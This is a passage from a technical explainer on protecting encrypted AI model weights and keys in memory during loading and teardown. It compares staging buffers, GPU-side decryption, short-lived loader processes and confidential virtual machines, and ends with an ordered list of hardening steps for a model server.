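- Any conversion to another number type belongs on the GPU, because on the main processor it would create another copy.

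A loader could also work tensor by tensor, but its buffer would then have to fit the largest tensor. In a language model, this is often the table that holds a vector for each token. With 151,936 tokens and 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the table takes up 1.2 GB, nearly 600 times the size of a 2 MiB piece.

Loading a tensor in smaller pieces complicates authentication, the check that nobody has altered the file. CryptoTensors stores one authentication code per tensor, so a loader that works in smaller pieces would send plaintext to the GPU before it could check the whole tensor. If the check then failed, the loader would have to refuse to start the model. CoreWeave's Tensorizer authenticates each chunk separately, so its format suits such a loader better.

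Both formats allow **decrypting in place**, which avoids a second buffer but does not by itself reduce the amount of plaintext in memory. A loader that reads the entire file into memory and decrypts it there ends up with 16 GB of readable weights.

### Decrypting on the GPU

If the GPU decrypts the weights, they never need to appear in main memory as plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which gives design principles for running models on hardware someone else controls, describes two arrangements for accelerators with built-in protection.

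In one design, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The main processor passes along encrypted weights it cannot read, so no staging buffer needs wiping. In the other, the main processor decrypts the weights inside a protected environment and re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator. The plaintext therefore passes through main memory, although the host cannot read it.

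Ordinary loading on an H100 in confidential mode follows the second pattern. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys when they connect. The sender encrypts all data before placing it in a staging buffer that the host can see, which *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls a bounce buffer. This buffer never contains plaintext, so it does not need to be wiped, but the virtual machine's own copy of the decrypted weights does.

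A loader could avoid that copy by sending the file to the GPU in its original encryption and decrypting it with a GPU program. But the data key and its schedule would then be in GPU memory and registers, which the C library's wipe functions cannot clear. The GPU program would have to clear them itself, and its compiler might delete the writes that do this.

### Ending the process that held the secrets

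A program can also end the process that made the copies instead of trying to find every one. Trail of Bits describes the simplest version, in which a worker process returns its result and the main program then kills the worker. This is harder with threads, because they share memory and the program has to clear their stacks and other storage explicitly.

For the model server, the worker would be a loader. The server allocates GPU memory and shares it with the loader, which fetches the data key, decrypts the weights into that memory and exits. The weights stay in GPU memory because the server still holds the allocation. The key, its key schedule, Python's immutable strings and the network buffers were all in the loader's memory, so a later bug in the server cannot expose them, even if the loader never wiped them.

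Separating the loader from the server also prevents an attacker who takes over the server from requesting the data key again, provided the loader runs under its own user account and only that account may contact the key service. The attacker can still read the weights through the server's access to the GPU. The server must start the loader, not the reverse, because a process that forks can pass its memory to its child.

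Ending the server process is also a more reliable way to unload a model than deleting the model inside the running process, because no forgotten reference or PyTorch cache remains afterward.

Ending a process does not erase its main memory unless the administrator has set `init_on_free`. With that setting, clearing memory at Arora's unpatched speed would delay the exit by about 1.4 seconds for 16 GB and 12 seconds for 140 GB. Trail of Bits mentions the more laborious alternative of overwriting all of a process's writable memory just before killing it. That would erase buffers whose purpose nobody knows, but not large blocks the process had already returned to the kernel. Trail of Bits adds that software can't guarantee what happens at the hardware level.

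Files also survive the process, including those in `/dev/shm`, a Linux directory kept in main memory that programs use to share data. If the loader writes decrypted weights there, they remain until someone deletes the file, and even then the kernel releases the pages without wiping them.

### Ending a confidential virtual machine

With a confidential virtual machine, main memory can be erased without overwriting it. According to Gu and colleagues, each such machine has its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses this key to encrypt data written to the memory chips and decrypt data read from them. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the hypervisor cannot access the key and that the key ceases to exist when the virtual machine ends. The chips may still contain 140 GB of data at that point, but nobody can decrypt it. Erasing memory this way takes the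 same time whatever the size of the model.

Memory encryption also protects the weights while the virtual machine is running, which wiping cannot do. A host that copies the memory gets only encrypted data. But the model's owner has to trust the processor's maker that the key is erased at shutdown, since software in the virtual machine cannot check this once the machine has stopped.

The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions keys for GPU memory, but Gu and colleagues report that the H100 does not encrypt its memory while it runs. The H100's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and tap the connections inside, so only access control protects the data there. A host can detach a GPU from one virtual machine and attach it to another, so ending the first virtual machine is not enough to protect the weights unless a reset also wipes the GPU.

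Each of these options removes something different:

| Option | What it removes | Whom it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small buffer, wiped at the end | Nearly all plaintext weights in main memory | Anyone with a later image of the machine, or its memory chips | Copies made by libraries the loader calls |
| Decrypting in place | The second buffer | Nobody, by itself | All the plaintext |
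| Decrypting on the GPU | All plaintext weights in main memory | Anyone who can read only main memory | Weights and key material on the GPU |
| Short-lived loader process | Keys and staging buffers from the server's memory | An attacker who exploits a bug in the server | Released pages, until the kernel reuses them |
| Ending the server process | Forgotten references and caches | Later users of the machine, if kernel and driver clear memory before reuse | Released pages and shared files |
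| Kernel clearing on free | The contents of released pages | Anyone with a later image of the machine | Memory that a process still holds |
| Ending a confidential virtual machine | The key to all its main memory | The host, later customers, thieves | GPU memory, until the reset |

### What operators document

The best-documented use of teardown protects users' data rather than weights. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes the servers that run Apple's larger models for iPhones and Macs. The software deletes a user's data after answering a request. It also periodically recycles the address spaces that handled the data, in case any remains in memory. Each restart gives the data volume a new random encryption key, which makes everything previously written to it unreadable. Apple describes protecting the models against alteration but not against copying.

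In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia GPUs and confidential virtual machines on Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists three measures that would also suit a model server. A separate process parses incoming network data, the system replaces the shared inference software after a short time, and a separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys, isolated from outside input. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to protect against attackers with privileged access.

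Frequent recycling keeps the data key in memory for longer in total if each restart loads the weights again. Apple gives no interval for recycling, but if the model server restarted every hour and held the key for two minutes per load, it would hold the key for 720 × 2 = 1,440 minutes over 30 days, instead of two minutes for a single load. The operator can avoid this by letting another process keep the weights in GPU memory while the process that handles requests restarts.

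Pattern Labs and Anthropic focus on who may obtain the key. In their reference design, the protected program creates a temporary key pair and sends the key service the public key, along with signed evidence of the code it is running. The service checks the evidence, encrypts the data key with that public key and sends it back. This also solves part of the residue problem, although the paper does not present it that way, because the network buffers that held the data key as readable text in the Python example now hold only an encrypted version. However, the program must also wipe the private key, which can decrypt any surviving copy of the reply.

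For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except while a server is loading weights, so that an attacker who takes over a running server cannot request the key. It also recommends destroying any plaintext copy left over from training once the encrypted version is ready, because that copy may be easier to steal than the one in the protected server. The paper does not discuss wiping the server's memory.

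Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* takes the same approach. Under that model, the key service releases the model's key only after verifying the software that requests it, and the platform's operator should never see plaintext weights or decrypted memory. The page also lists threats this does not cover, including vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, side channels and physical attacks. Ordinary wiping still matters for vulnerable code because programs inside the virtual machine read encrypted memory as plaintext, so a bug like Heartbleed would return a leftover data key just as it would on an unprotected server.

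Large models need several GPUs, so the protection has to cover the links between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode, Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) exchange data with one another unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a protected unit of 72 GPUs in the company's Vera Rubin systems. Google claims similar properties for the TPUs, its own accelerators, in its Private AI Compute service. It says that only software whose identity has been verified runs on the trusted machines, and that administrators have no access to that software.

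### An order of work for the model server

The 16 GB model server can apply these measures in order of what they gain for the effort:

1. **Wipe the data key and its schedule.** They amount to 272 bytes and open every copy of the encrypted file. The loader should receive the key into one fixed buffer, decrypt in a compiled library that clears its own key schedule, and call `memset_explicit` on the buffer as soon as it has decrypted the last piece. If the key service encrypts its reply to a temporary key, the loader wipes the private half as well.
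2. **Bound the staging buffers.** A single pinned buffer of 2 MiB replaces copies that could otherwise add up to 48 GB of plaintext writes across main memory. Decrypted weights should never go to a temporary file.
3. **Leave the rest to teardown.** The loading code runs in a process of its own, which exits before the server accepts its first request. To unload the model, the operator ends the server process and does not rely on `del model`. If memory images are a concern, the kernel can clear pages on release. If the host itself is untrusted, the server belongs in a confidential virtual machine from the start, and unloading means ending that machine and resetting the GPU.

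The first two steps need changes to only a few parts of the loader. The third takes more time because the weights must be loaded again after every restart, but it also covers copies that nobody knew about.
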